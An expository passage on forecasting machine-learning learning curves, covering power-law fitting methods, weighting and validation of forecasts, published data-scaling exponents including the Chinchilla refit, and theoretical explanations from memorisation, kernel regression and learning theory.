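If the example classifier followed this pattern, it would have a test error of 15.6% and a training error of 0.4% at n = 1,000, and 11.0% and 5.0% at n = 10,000. Each pair adds up to 16%, and the asymptote is half of that, 8%. The difference between the two errors falls from about 15 to 6 points over a tenfold increase in data, which gives an exponent of 0.4. Training and test errors at two sizes are therefore enough to find all three parameters. At n = 100, however, the formula would give an impossible training error of −11%, so the method can only apply once n is fairly large.

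Cortes and colleagues first tested it on simple linear classifiers that separated the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They predicted the curves up to 15,360 examples very well from measurements at up to 2,560. They then trained the new digit-reading network described in the first section on three smaller sets and predicted that its test error at 60,000 examples would be less than half its predecessor's. When they trained it on all 60,000, the error was close to the prediction.

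The method depends on the training error being informative. Many modern networks are large enough to fit every training example perfectly, so their training error is zero at every training sample size. The sum and difference of the test and training errors then both equal the test error, and the asymptote is as hard to find as before.

### How much each measurement should count

Errors measured at small training sizes are noisier and further from the sizes the analyst wants to predict, which are both reasons to give them less weight. In 2012, Figueroa and colleagues used a simple scheme that gives the jth of m measurements, ordered from smallest to largest training size, a weight of j/m.

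They tested it on three classification tasks, two with sentences from hospital records and one with artificial waveforms. For each task they drew one curve with randomly chosen training examples and three with active learning, in which the algorithm picks the examples predicted to be most useful. Each of the 12 curves had a point every 16 examples. They fitted the power law to the first 5 points of each curve, then the first 6, and so on, for 568 fits in all, and compared each prediction with the rest of the curve. The average prediction error fell below 0.01, or 1 percentage point of accuracy, after 80 to 560 training examples, depending on the curve.

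The weighted fit was compared with the same fit without weights, which Mukherjee and colleagues had used for gene-activity data. Weighting gave a lower average error on 11 of the 12 curves and tied on the other. On the random-sampling curve for separating smokers from non-smokers, it reduced the typical error (root mean squared) from 2.01 to 1.15 percentage points. The worst fit on that curve was off by 11 percentage points with or without weights.

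Figueroa and colleagues averaged every point over 100 runs, drawing on thousands of labelled sentences, and scored the models on at least 1,000 separate test cases. The figure of 80 to 560 is therefore not the number of labels a project needs before it can forecast its own curve. A team with only 80 labelled sentences would have a much rougher curve to work from. Nine of the 12 curves also used selected rather than random examples, so they are not learning curves in the strict sense.

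Hoiem and colleagues weight each measurement by the inverse of its variance, which they estimate with the noise model from the previous section, and then divide the weight by the number of models trained at that size. Without this division, 16 models trained on small subsets would affect the fit much more than a single model trained on all the data, even though the full dataset is closest to the sizes of interest.

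They tested this on 16 image classifiers for CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, by leaving out one training set size at a time and predicting performance at that size from the others. The average prediction error was 1.04 percentage points with the full weighting and 1.21 without weights. At the largest size, 400 images per class, the errors were 0.85 and 1.26 points. The benefit is modest but requires no extra training.

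### Testing the forecast

A formula with more parameters will nearly always pass closer to the points it was fitted to, so a close fit is weak evidence that it will predict well. When Hoiem and colleagues added a fourth parameter to the power law, the share of variance explained rose from 99.8% to 99.9%, but the average prediction error on left-out sizes also rose, from 1.04 to 1.30 points. Fixing the exponent at 0.5, which leaves two parameters, gave an average error of 1.42 points. Three parameters therefore predicted better than two or four on these curves, but four did better in the much larger comparison in *LCDB 1.0*. The number of measured sizes may explain part of this difference, since a curve with only five provides little information for estimating a fourth parameter.

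The remedy is to hold out the largest sizes. With measurements at sizes from 313 to 20,000, the analyst fits every candidate formula to the sizes up to 5,000, compares the predictions at 10,000 and 20,000 with the measured errors, and refits the best candidate to all the points. Holding out a size in the middle is an easier test because the formula is fitted to points on both sides of it. Accurate predictions at the largest sizes support extrapolating about as far again, here by a factor of four, but are much weaker evidence for extrapolating by a factor of 100.

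An interval around the forecast should reflect the noise in the measurements. If c is treated as known, the variance of the fitted error at size n is

Var(a) + 2·n^(-c)·Cov(a, b) + n^(-2c)·Var(b)

and the fitted error plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this gives a 95% interval. As n grows, the last two terms vanish and only the uncertainty in the asymptote is left. Figueroa and colleagues compute an interval from the curvature of the fit instead. In one of their examples it was wide with 6 points and much narrower with 11.

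Such intervals are usually too narrow. The formula above ignores the uncertainty in c, and none of these intervals accounts for the power law being the wrong formula. They also rely on roughly normal errors. Turan tested many classifiers and found that the scores of models trained on different subsets of the same size were rarely normally distributed, especially when the subsets were small. Averages over many subsets are closer to normal. A more cautious approach is to resample the measurements repeatedly, redo the entire fit each time, including the search for c, and look at the spread of the predictions.

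### Why the parameters wobble

Hoiem and colleagues did something similar with a network trained from scratch to recognise types of places. They simulated 100 sets of four error measurements, one for each training size, with noise matched to their real results, and fitted a curve to each set. The predicted error at the largest size varied little between the curves, but the asymptote varied widely.

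Very different parameters can produce almost the same curve over the measured range. For this network, Hoiem and colleagues report one fit with an asymptote a of 33.2% and an exponent c of 0.26, and another with c fixed at 0.5 and an asymptote of 44.4%. The two curves stay within about 0.6 percentage points of each other from 200 to 1,600 images per class. A higher asymptote leaves less excess error, which has to shrink faster to match the same measurements, so a and c rise together. For another network, the best fit had an asymptote of −2.2%, which is impossible for an error rate. When this happens, the measurements do not determine the asymptote, and the analyst should refit with the constraint a ≥ 0.

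This trade-off also makes it risky to interpret patterns among fitted parameters. Hoiem and colleagues noticed that large exponents tended to come with high asymptotes and suggested that how the networks were trained was the cause, but noise in the fits would produce the same pattern. Cortes and colleagues found the opposite on their digit tasks, where higher asymptotes went with smaller exponents, which this kind of noise cannot easily explain.

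Two other summaries are steadier. One is the fitted error at a size N within the data, usually the full training set. The other is what Hoiem and colleagues call data-reliance, which measures how strongly the error depends on the amount of data near N:

β_N = 2·b·c·N^(-c)

It gives a quick estimate of the error after multiplying the data by k:

error(k·N) ≈ error(N) − β_N·(1 − 1/√k)

Quadrupling the data lowers the error by about half of β_N, and cutting the data to a quarter raises it by about β_N. The two fits for the place-recognition network have very different asymptotes but give almost the same data-reliance at 400 images per class, 12.9 and 13.2 points. Two networks with equal error at N can differ in data-reliance, and the one with the higher value should gain more from extra data.

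For the example classifier at N = 10,000, the error is 11.0% and β_N is 2 × 0.4 × 3.0, or 2.4 points. The estimated error at 40,000 examples is 9.8%, and the true value is 9.7%. The approximation treats the exponent as 0.5 instead of 0.4, so it becomes less accurate further from N = 10,000. For an unlimited sample, it gives an error of 8.6%, while the true asymptote is 8%.

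## Which exponents have been measured

Published exponents for training sample size range from about 0.07 to 0.6. Extra examples help more on some tasks than on others, but much of this spread comes from the choice of error measure and from whether the researchers fitted an asymptote. A newly fitted exponent is therefore best compared with values obtained in the same way.

### Four domains in 2017

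Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured learning curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they shuffled a large dataset and drew training sets that roughly doubled in size over two to three orders of magnitude. For each training set they searched for the network size with the lowest error on a fixed validation set, so network size can vary along a curve. They fitted b·n^(-c), without a nonzero asymptote.

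| Task | Error measure | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | Cross-entropy | 0.066 |
| Predicting the next character | Cross-entropy | 0.094 |
| German-to-English translation | Share of wrong tokens | 0.128 |
| Speech recognition | Character error rate | 0.299 |
| Image classification | First guess wrong (top-1) | 0.309 |
| Image classification | Cross-entropy | 0.35 |
| Image classification | All of first five guesses wrong (top-5) | 0.488 |

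Hestness and colleagues give the range of exponents as 0.07 to 0.35, which leaves out the top-5 result. Without an asymptote, doubling the data lowers the loss by about 4% if the exponent is 0.066, and lowers the error by 19% if it is 0.309. Most of the theories they knew of predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1.

Within a domain, the exponent hardly changed from one network to another. Two word-prediction architectures had exponents within about 1% of each other. Doubling the number of layers in one of them made it about 1.5% worse, but its relative gain from more data stayed the same. Two very different speech recognisers both had an exponent of 0.299. In character prediction, a different optimiser lowered the loss by about 5% but moved the exponent only from 0.094 to 0.095. Because that curve is so shallow, the 5% gain is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much data at every sample size.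 Hestness and colleagues concluded that the domain sets the exponent c, while architecture mostly shifts the coefficient b.

Like Zhao and Ren, Hestness et al. (2017) divide a typical learning curve into three regions: one where the model does little better than guessing, one where error follows a power law, and one where only irreducible error remains. Their image networks were still close to guessing with fewer than about 25 images per class. Only on toy problems did they reach irreducible error, which includes the Bayes error and the error added by mislabelled cases. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. Larger networks kept improving, so these two plateaued because they were too small.

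Some curves also drifted above the power law at the largest sample sizes. Adjusting the batch size and learning rate usually closed much of the gap, so poor tuning was probably the cause. However, tuning harder wherever a curve departs from a power law also makes the results more likely to fit one.

Letting the network grow with the data also changes the exponent. For translation, the learning curves of two fixed-size networks had exponents of 0.36 and 0.30 when fitted with an asymptote, compared with 0.128 when the best network was chosen at each training set size. A fixed network's error soon approaches its asymptote, and the excess above it shrinks quickly, while the error of a network that can grow falls more slowly but for longer.

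### Why the error measure matters

The three image exponents come from the same kind of network trained on the same pictures, but they differ because the error measures do not fall in proportion to each other. For example, if the mean squared error falls as n^(-0.4), its square root falls as n^(-0.2), although both describe the same predictions. Hestness and colleagues say that the cross-entropy exponent is not directly comparable with the other two because the measures have different ranges. A difference in range alone would not change the exponent, since multiplying every error by a constant changes b but not c.

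Another common measure for classifiers is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every correct probability leaves the AUC unchanged, but it worsens the cross-entropy and may worsen the error rate. Extra data that fixed only this fault would lower the cross-entropy without changing the AUC.

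The measures can have different exponents even when the probabilities are right. For example, a hypothetical classifier's scores for two equally common classes might follow bell curves of equal width, with centres 2 standard deviations apart after training on 1,000 examples and 3 apart after 10,000.

| Measure | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | Exponent between the two sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
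| Error rate | 15.9% | 6.7% | 0.38 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.356 | 0.166 | 0.33 |
| 1 − AUC | 7.9% | 1.7% | 0.67 |

All three measures would reach zero if the classes separated completely, so a missing asymptote does not explain the difference. A project whose AUC has a fitted exponent of 0.6 is not necessarily learning faster than one whose error rate has a fitted exponent of 0.35.

### One dataset, two exponents

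The best-known data exponent for large language models comes from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, usually called the Chinchilla paper after the model it introduced. They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the cross-entropy loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For a fixed model size, this is the usual power law with n = D, a = E + A/N^α, b = B and c = β. They reported a β of 0.28.

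In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the runs in the original Chinchilla paper from the positions and colours of the points in one of its figures. They dropped five outliers, refitted the original paper's formula and got a β of 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02.

The cause was mostly a fault in the original fitting. Hoffmann and colleagues had minimised the average misfit over the runs instead of the sum. This made the values so small that the optimiser stopped before reaching the best parameters, as members of the team later confirmed. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The early stopping also narrowed their confidence intervals, because the fits to resampled data barely moved from their starting points. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that intervals as narrow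 as the published ones would take about 600,000 training runs.

The wrong exponent was hard to notice because the two formulas give similar losses over much of the measured range. For a model with a billion parameters, the original formula (with the unrounded β) gives a loss of 2.762 at 5 billion tokens, and the refit gives 2.765. At 100 billion tokens, the losses are 2.355 and 2.372. The refit combines a higher exponent with a higher asymptote, 2.17 instead of 2.05. The same trade-off made the parameters unstable in the image fits of the previous section. The choice of exponent matters more for larger datasets. Halving the data term takes about 11 times as many tokens with the original exponent, but fewer than 7 times with the refitted one. The refit describes the runs significantly better, so 0.37 is the better estimate.

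Some ambiguity remains even with a better optimiser. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting method to four collections of language-model runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data, then searched for other parameters that fitted at least as well. When they extended these fits to 300 times the largest computation in the data, the predicted computation needed to reach a given loss differed between fits by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arose because the standard method had missed the best fit. But on artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

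*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that the Chinchilla paper's advice on dividing computation between model size and data has held up better than its exponent.

### Measurements from 2026

Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs separately for each model size. The exponents mostly fell between 0.3 and 0.6 and averaged 0.41, so a single β for all sizes is a simplification. They also trained their own small language models on web text. These were transformers (the network design behind current language models) with only two layers, and their exponents ranged from 0.48 to 0.55.

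Such values are six to eight times the 2017 exponent for predicting words, and the missing asymptote probably explains much of the gap. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the total loss of a billion-parameter model has a log-log slope of only 0.08 at 5 billion tokens and 0.03 at 100 billion, although β is 0.37. Exponents for training computation show the same effect, since the Chinchilla data give about 0.15 for excess loss and about 0.05 for total loss, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026).

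*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the true exponent for current language models is one-third regardless of the text, and cites both 0.28 and 0.37 as support. The 0.28 came from a faulty fit and should not count. The 0.37 is within two standard errors of one-third, but Barkeshli and colleagues' 0.51 is well above one-third, and predictions from the statistics of text are much lower, at 0.14 to 0.19. Liu and Gore also report exponents of 0.31 to 0.37 for four models from the public Pythia family, but these describe the loss over the course of training, so they are exponents of training curves rather than learning curves.

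Outside language, *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) reports a data exponent of 0.57, with a fitted loss floor of 2.90, for a model trained on data from up to about 200 million biological cells. The fit used 22 combinations of model size and dataset size. With only a narrow range of dataset sizes, the data term would have been too flat to determine the exponent.

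### Drug response in cancer cell lines

In *Learning curves for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines*, Partin, Brettin and colleagues (2021) asked whether more laboratory tests would improve predictions of how strongly a drug slows the growth of tumour cells. Each example paired one drug with one cell line, a population of tumour cells that laboratories keep growing. The target was the area under the dose-response curve (AUC), a number from 0 to 1. This AUC is unrelated to the one used for classifiers.

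Partin and colleagues compared two neural networks and two versions of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. One network took gene activity and drug chemistry as a single list of inputs, and the other processed them separately before combining them. For most combinations of model and dataset, they trained on ten nested sample sizes in each of 20 random splits and fitted a power law with an asymptote to the mean absolute error. They report forecasts rather than exponents, so the table shows the relative drop in error they expect from doubling the training data.

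| Dataset (training examples) | Tuned trees | Single-input network | Two-input network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDSC1 (115,863) | 4.1% | 7.1% | 7.3% |
| GDSC2 (78,423) | 4.2% | 6.6% | 6.3% |
| CTRP (203,650) | 5.2% | 10.2% | 15.0% |
| NCI-60 (675,000) | 3.9% | 6.6% | 4.7% |

Trees with default settings had almost levelled off, with forecast gains below 1% on every dataset. For the models in the table, the percentages correspond to log-log slopes in total error of about 0.06 to 0.23, similar to many of the 2017 exponents, which also describe total error. Cutting error by 10% takes 1.6 times as much data for the two-input network on CTRP, but 27 times as much for the tuned trees on NCI-60.

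On the two GDSC datasets, the networks would gain about equally from more data, as the 2017 finding about architecture implies. On CTRP, the two-input network has a clearly steeper curve, so architecture can change more than the constant. But Partin and colleagues chose each model's settings once, on 80% of the data, and reused them at smaller sizes, which can make a curve too steep. They also split the drug-cell pairs at random, so the same drugs and cell lines appear in both training and test sets. The curves therefore show the value of testing more pairs of drugs and cell lines already in the training data, and could look quite different for a new drug.

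### The logarithm and other rivals

Sun and colleagues at Google claimed in 2017 that the precision of image recognition rises with the logarithm of the amount of data. Hestness and colleagues called this conclusion curious. Viering and Loog object that precision has an upper limit, and they cite another large image study that did find diminishing returns.

Measurements over a short range can hardly settle the matter, because a power law with a small exponent looks much like a logarithm. Multiplying n by k multiplies the excess error by

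k^(-c) = e^(-c·ln k) ≈ 1 − c·ln k

as long as c·ln k is small. With c = 0.1, ten times as much data leaves 79% of the excess under the power law and 77% under the logarithm. With a thousand times as much, the figures are 50% and 31%.

Viering and Loog criticise the early studies of deep networks more broadly for fitting power laws without testing any other formula or analysing how good the fit was. These studies include the one by Hestness and colleagues and a 2020 study of language models by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Viering and Loog considered the power law only a good candidate.

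Power laws and exponentials are easier to tell apart when the training sizes span a wide range. An exponential flattens too soon to fit an error that keeps falling steadily through several tenfold increases in data. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted both formulas, each with an asymptote, to their learning curves. The mean squared error of the power-law fit was 50 to 100 times smaller than that of the exponential fit.

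A long range is less help in separating the power law from its close relatives. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested a version of the Chinchilla formula in which model size and data interact:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

They fitted both formulas to two collections of 404 and 134 runs, after holding out the runs with the most data for each model size. On the held-out runs, the extra parameter k reduced the average prediction error from 1.98% to 0.88% in one collection and from 1.44% to 0.58% in the other. With k in the formula, the excess loss of a very large model falls with exponent k·β, so this β is not comparable with the one in the Chinchilla paper.

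The original formula also extrapolates less well than it fits. Li and Maddison (2026), in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, fitted it to the lower-compute Chinchilla runs and predicted the higher-compute ones, which used up to 50 times as much computation as any run in the fit. The predictions were noticeably off, although the formula described those runs well when the fit included them.

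## Why simple learners follow power laws

Neural networks are difficult to analyse, so most mathematical work on learning curves concerns simpler learners, whose exponents can be calculated from the model and the data source. The oldest results give an exponent of 0.5 or 1, which is larger than most measured exponents. Smaller exponents appear when the data source has an endless supply of increasingly rare things to learn.

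### Models with a fixed number of parameters

Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a coin lands heads as the share of heads in n tosses. The variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n, so the typical error shrinks as n^(-1/2). Cross-entropy is flat at its minimum, and a small error m raises it by about m²/(2p(1 − p)). The average of m² is the variance, so p cancels and the expected excess loss is about 1/(2n), ignoring the rare samples that are all heads or all tails.

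Each further parameter adds about as much. According to Viering and Loog, Amari and Murata showed in 1993 that a well-specified model with d parameters, fitted by maximum likelihood, has

test loss = H + d/(2n)
training loss = H − d/(2n)

once n is large. Well-specified means that some setting of the parameters gives the true probabilities, and H is the lowest possible cross-entropy. A model with 50 parameters would have an excess loss of 0.025 at 1,000 examples and 0.0025 at 10,000. Cortes and colleagues assumed the same symmetry between test and training error in their fitting method, but left the exponent free.

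The number of parameters affects the scale b but leaves the exponent c at 1. If no parameter values give the true probabilities, H becomes the loss of the closest available model and d becomes an effective number of parameters, but c is still 1. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, points out that virtually any model with a fixed number of parameters follows this kind of power law when it has far more examples than parameters. The exponent is 1 for losses that are quadratic near their minimum and 0.5 for absolute error. Hestness and colleagues found exponents well below both values, and Hutter conjectures that explaining these smaller exponents requires data too varied for any finite model to capture fully.

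### Why a worst-case bound is not a learning curve

Exponents of 0.5 and 1 also come from a separate theory, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, whose guarantees hold for every possible data source. These guarantees depend on the VC dimension of the set of rules the learner can choose from. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. If some rule in the set is perfect, the best guarantee on the expected error is proportional to the VC dimension divided by n, as *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) recounts. If no rule is perfect, the best guarantee on how much the learner's error exceeds the best rule's falls as n^(-1/2). *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) traces this result to work from 1974 and 1994.

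Viering and Loog note that people have cited such bounds to justify fitting power laws, and they object to the inference. A learning curve follows one source throughout, but the worst source at n = 100 may not be the worst at n = 1,000.

Suppose a learner gets every case right except those of one rare kind, which make up a share q of all cases and which it gets right only after training on one. Its expected error after n training examples is q·(1 − q)^n, the chance that the next case is of the rare kind multiplied by the chance that none of the training examples was. For any fixed q, this error falls exponentially with n. With q = 1%, it is 0.37% after 100 examples and 0.00004% after 1,000.

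A guarantee that holds for every q must use the worst q at each n, which is about 1/n. The worst-case error is then 0.37% at 100 examples, 0.037% at 1,000 and 0.0037% at 10,000. This is a power law with exponent 1, although the learning curve for each fixed q is exponential.

The bound only limits how high a learning curve can go. Viering and Loog point out that a curve can fall faster than the bound or even wiggle beneath it. PAC bounds also usually hold with high probability over the choice of training set, whereas a learning curve is an average over training sets, and converting a PAC bound into a bound on that average can change its shape.

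### Learning from rare cases

A source with many rare kinds of case, instead of one, can produce a real power law. In Hutter's model, every case belongs to one of infinitely many kinds, and all cases of a kind have the same correct answer. The learner simply memorises. It answers correctly if it has seen the kind before and counts as wrong if it has not. If kind k has probability p_k, the expected error is

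error(n) = Σ p_k·(1 − p_k)^n

where each term has the same form as in the example above. Now let the kinds run from most to least common, with p_k = C·k^(-s). The constant C makes the probabilities add up to 1, which is only possible if s is greater than 1. The exponent follows in three steps.

1. After n examples, the learner has almost certainly met the kinds whose probability is well above 1/n and almost certainly missed those well below it. The boundary is the kind K for which C·K^(-s) = 1/n, so K = (Cn)^(1/s).
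2. The error is roughly the total probability of the kinds beyond K. Replacing the sum by an integral gives C·K^(1-s)/(s − 1).
3. Substituting K gives an error proportional to n^(-(s-1)/s).

The exponent is therefore c = (s − 1)/s. The sharp boundary in step 1 is crude, but it affects only the constant. Replacing (1 − p_k)^n by e^(-n·p_k) and integrating over all kinds gives

error(n) ≈ (C^(1/s)/s)·Γ(1 − 1/s)·n^(-(s-1)/s)

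where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions.

For s = 2, C is 6/π², or about 0.608, and the formula becomes 0.69·n^(-0.5). The error is about 0.069 at n = 100 and 0.0069 at n = 10,000. Over the same range, the boundary moves from about the 8th most common kind to about the 78th. Hutter gives the same exponent but a constant of 0.886, because the paper's smooth approximation starts from k^(-2) without the factor of 0.608.

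| Frequency exponent s | Learning-curve exponent c | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | about 2,000 times |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 32 times |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 8 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.8 times |

The model thus produces the range of measured exponents that models with a fixed number of parameters cannot produce. Small exponents occur when the source has a heavy tail, meaning that rare kinds together make up a large share of the cases.

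Each kind's contribution to the error still falls exponentially, at a rate set by how common the kind is. The contributions of common kinds vanish early, so the remaining error comes from rarer kinds, whose contributions shrink more slowly. When the frequencies follow a power law, this pattern repeats at every scale, so each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error.

If all kinds are equally common, there are no rarer kinds to keep the error high after the common ones have been learned. With 100 equally likely kinds, every term in the sum is the same, so the error is 0.99^n, which falls exponentially.

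| Training examples | 100 equally likely kinds | Frequencies falling as k^(-2) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36.6% | 6.9% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 4.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.7% |

Equally common kinds are harder to learn at first, because none is common enough to pick up quickly. After that, every 69 additional examples halve the error, regardless of how many came before. For the power-law source, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples removes only about two-thirds of the error.

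Even when the frequencies fall exponentially with k, which leaves very little in the tail, the error follows a power law with exponent 1. Hutter concludes that power laws are in a weak sense universal when there are infinitely many kinds, but that exponents below 1 occur only when the frequencies have a heavy tail.

### How far the rare-cases explanation goes

The experiments in *Learning Curve Theory* mostly check the algebra. On artificial data with s = 2 and s = 1.1, the fitted exponents were close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.09, with visible deviations only at very small n. Another experiment used the first 20,469 words of a book and treated each distinct word as a kind. A power law fitted the curve reasonably well, but at larger n the error fell faster than the fit. The text contains a finite number of distinct words, more than half of which occur only once, so the curve eventually becomes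 exponential. Real sources may likewise follow the power law only until the learner has seen nearly all of the rare kinds.

When labels are noisy, a memoriser has to average the labels it has seen for each kind or take a majority vote. Under squared error, its loss then has three parts: the noise itself, a term proportional to 1/n from estimating each average, and the same n^(-(s-1)/s) term as before. Of the two parts that shrink, the last shrinks more slowly, so the exponent at large n does not change. With a finite number of kinds, however, the loss above the noise falls as 1/n instead of exponentially.

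Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic as a description of deep learning, chiefly because a memoriser never generalises from one kind to a similar one. Novikov derives the same exponent from a more general version of the model, which also leaves out generalisation. Novikov argues that the shape of a learning curve depends mainly on how often different situations occur, and only secondarily on the learner.

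That conclusion depends on the learner picking up every situation equally easily. Novikov also works out a case in which all situations are equally common, but the chance of mastering a new one is proportional to error^a, so it falls as the learner's remaining error falls. The error then declines as n^(-1/a). With a = 2, the exponent is 0.5, the same as for the memoriser with s = 2. A measured exponent of 0.5 therefore doesn't prove that rare cases are the cause, and Novikov accepts that different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. Counting how often each kind of situation occurs in the data would be a more direct test.

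### Kernel methods and Gaussian processes

A memoriser is useless for inputs that rarely repeat exactly, such as temperatures or images. Kernel methods can instead use similar inputs, with a function called a kernel scoring the similarity of any two. Kernel ridge regression predicts a number for a new input by taking a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs. The weights are fitted to the training outputs, with a penalty on overly complicated functions. Gaussian process regression starts from a probability distribution over functions, in which the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. The two methods make the same predictions if the assumed noise corresponds to the penalty. *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression with power-law priors and targets* (Jin, Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021) uses this equivalence to transfer results from one method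 to the other.

*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) lists memorisation and kernel regression as alternative sources of power-law curves. It also combines ideas from this literature in a model of structured data, which belongs with the discussion of neural networks.

For a given distribution of inputs, a kernel has a list of basic patterns, typically ordered from smooth to finely detailed, and the learner's functions are weighted sums of these patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, λ_i, which is the variance of its weight under the Gaussian process before any data is used. A pattern with a small eigenvalue is therefore expected to contribute little to the function.

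The learning curve follows from how well the data pin down each weight. With noise of variance σ² in the training outputs, n examples measure a weight with a variance of about σ²/n. Combining this with the prior variance λ_i leaves a variance of λ_i·σ²/(σ² + n·λ_i), and adding up all the patterns gives

error(n) ≈ Σ λ_i·σ²/(σ² + n·λ_i)

Here the error is the mean squared difference between the prediction and the true function, excluding the noise in new outputs. It is averaged over both training sets and functions drawn from the prior. Viering and Loog report that the approximation works well at large n but not at small n.

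Suppose the eigenvalues fall as i^(-r), with r greater than 1. The data dominate the estimate for patterns whose eigenvalue is above σ²/n. There are about (n/σ²)^(1/r) of these, each with an error of about σ²/n, so together they contribute about (n/σ²)^(-(r-1)/r). The remaining patterns are nearly unlearned, like the kinds missing from the memoriser's training sample, and their error, roughly the sum of their eigenvalues, scales as the same power of n. The total error therefore falls with exponent (r − 1)/r, which is the memoriser's formula with r in place of s.

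### When noise changes the exponent

This exponent holds only when the error has fallen well below the noise variance. When the error is well above it, the exponent is r − 1. Sollich and Halees illustrate the change in *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*. With two training examples, the expected error dips around each one and is as high as before everywhere else, so most of it comes from regions without data. With 100 examples, the dips cover the whole range of inputs. After that, more examples help mainly by averaging out noise, which reduces the error more slowly.

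For example, a common kernel for rough, jagged functions has r = 2. Its learning curve starts with an exponent of 1 and later settles at 0.5, although the source and the learner stay the same.

Cui, Loureiro and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression*, worked out the same change for kernel ridge regression. With the best penalty at each n, a noise-free exponent of q becomes q/(1 + q) once noise dominates the error. If q = 1 and constants are ignored, the change comes at around 100 examples for a noise variance of 0.01 and around a million for a variance of 0.000001. They had set out to explain why recent studies reported faster rates than the classical theory, which was because those studies used noise-free data while the classical rates were for noisy data. They also found the change of slope on real datasets.

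Extrapolating from an exponent fitted to the steep early part of the curve will make the forecast too optimistic. If the penalty shrinks too quickly as n grows, the learner fits the noise, and the excess error levels off at about the noise variance. This plateau remains however much data is added, but a stronger penalty can remove it.

### The target function matters too

So far, we have assumed that the true function is a typical draw from the learner's own prior. Jin and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that if the true function's weights on the patterns fall as i^(-β), then for a fixed noise level the exponent is the smaller of (r − 1)/r and (2β − 1)/r. The first rate comes from suppressing noise and the second from learning the true function. If the true function contains a pattern that the kernel cannot represent at all, the error levels off at a positive constant.

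They illustrated this with points on a circle and a kernel with r = 4, keeping the noise the same and repeating each run 20 times. The theory predicts an exponent of 0.75 for a smooth wave and 0.25 for a sawtooth, whose sudden jumps require many fine patterns. For a parabola, which includes patterns missing from this kernel, it predicts that the error will not fall to zero. The measured curves matched all three predictions. The inputs and the learner were identical throughout, so the frequency of different inputs cannot explain the differences between the curves.

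These results do not explain why eigenvalues follow a power law. Wortsman and Loureiro (2025), in *Kernel ridge regression under power-law data*, show how the eigenvalues of certain kernels inherit this decay from normally distributed inputs whose variance falls as a power law from one direction to the next. The decay also depends on the number of measurements in each input. Jin and colleagues cite a result that r = 1 + 1/d for the kernel of an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer, where d is now the number of input measurements. With a target typical of the prior, the learning curve's exponent is 1/(d + 1), which is only 0.09 for ten measurements.

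Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, tested this reasoning on images. They estimated the eigenvalues and patterns from the covariances between pixels, and used the labels to work out how strongly the target depends on each pattern. From these they accurately predicted whole learning curves, both constants and slopes, on three image collections. This is much stronger evidence than a good power-law fit, because they did not adjust the formula to the measured errors. The result applies to kernel regression, whose patterns stay fixed during training, whereas ordinary neural networks can learn new ones.

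Sollich and Halees constructed problems with identical eigenvalues but different learning curves, so any formula that uses only the eigenvalues must be wrong for some of them.

### Three possible shapes

All these results assume a particular learner and particular frequencies or eigenvalues. Bousquet and colleagues asked instead how fast the best possible learner can improve, given only the set of candidate rules. Their theorem has several assumptions:

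- The task has two classes, and the examples are independent draws from one fixed source.
- The set contains at least three candidate rules, and some of them have zero error or come as close to zero as one likes.
- A single algorithm has to achieve the rate for every such source, but the constants may differ from source to source.

Under these assumptions, the best achievable rate can only be exponential, a power law with an exponent of exactly 1, or arbitrarily slow.

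A learner that chooses from a finite set of rules improves at an exponential rate. The probability that a rule with an error of at least ε makes no mistakes on n examples is at most (1 − ε)^n. If there are 1,000 rules and every imperfect one has an error of at least 5%, the chance that any imperfect rule has made no mistakes is at most 3.5% after 200 examples and about one in a million after 400. A learner that picks any rule with no mistakes is then almost certain to pick a perfect one.

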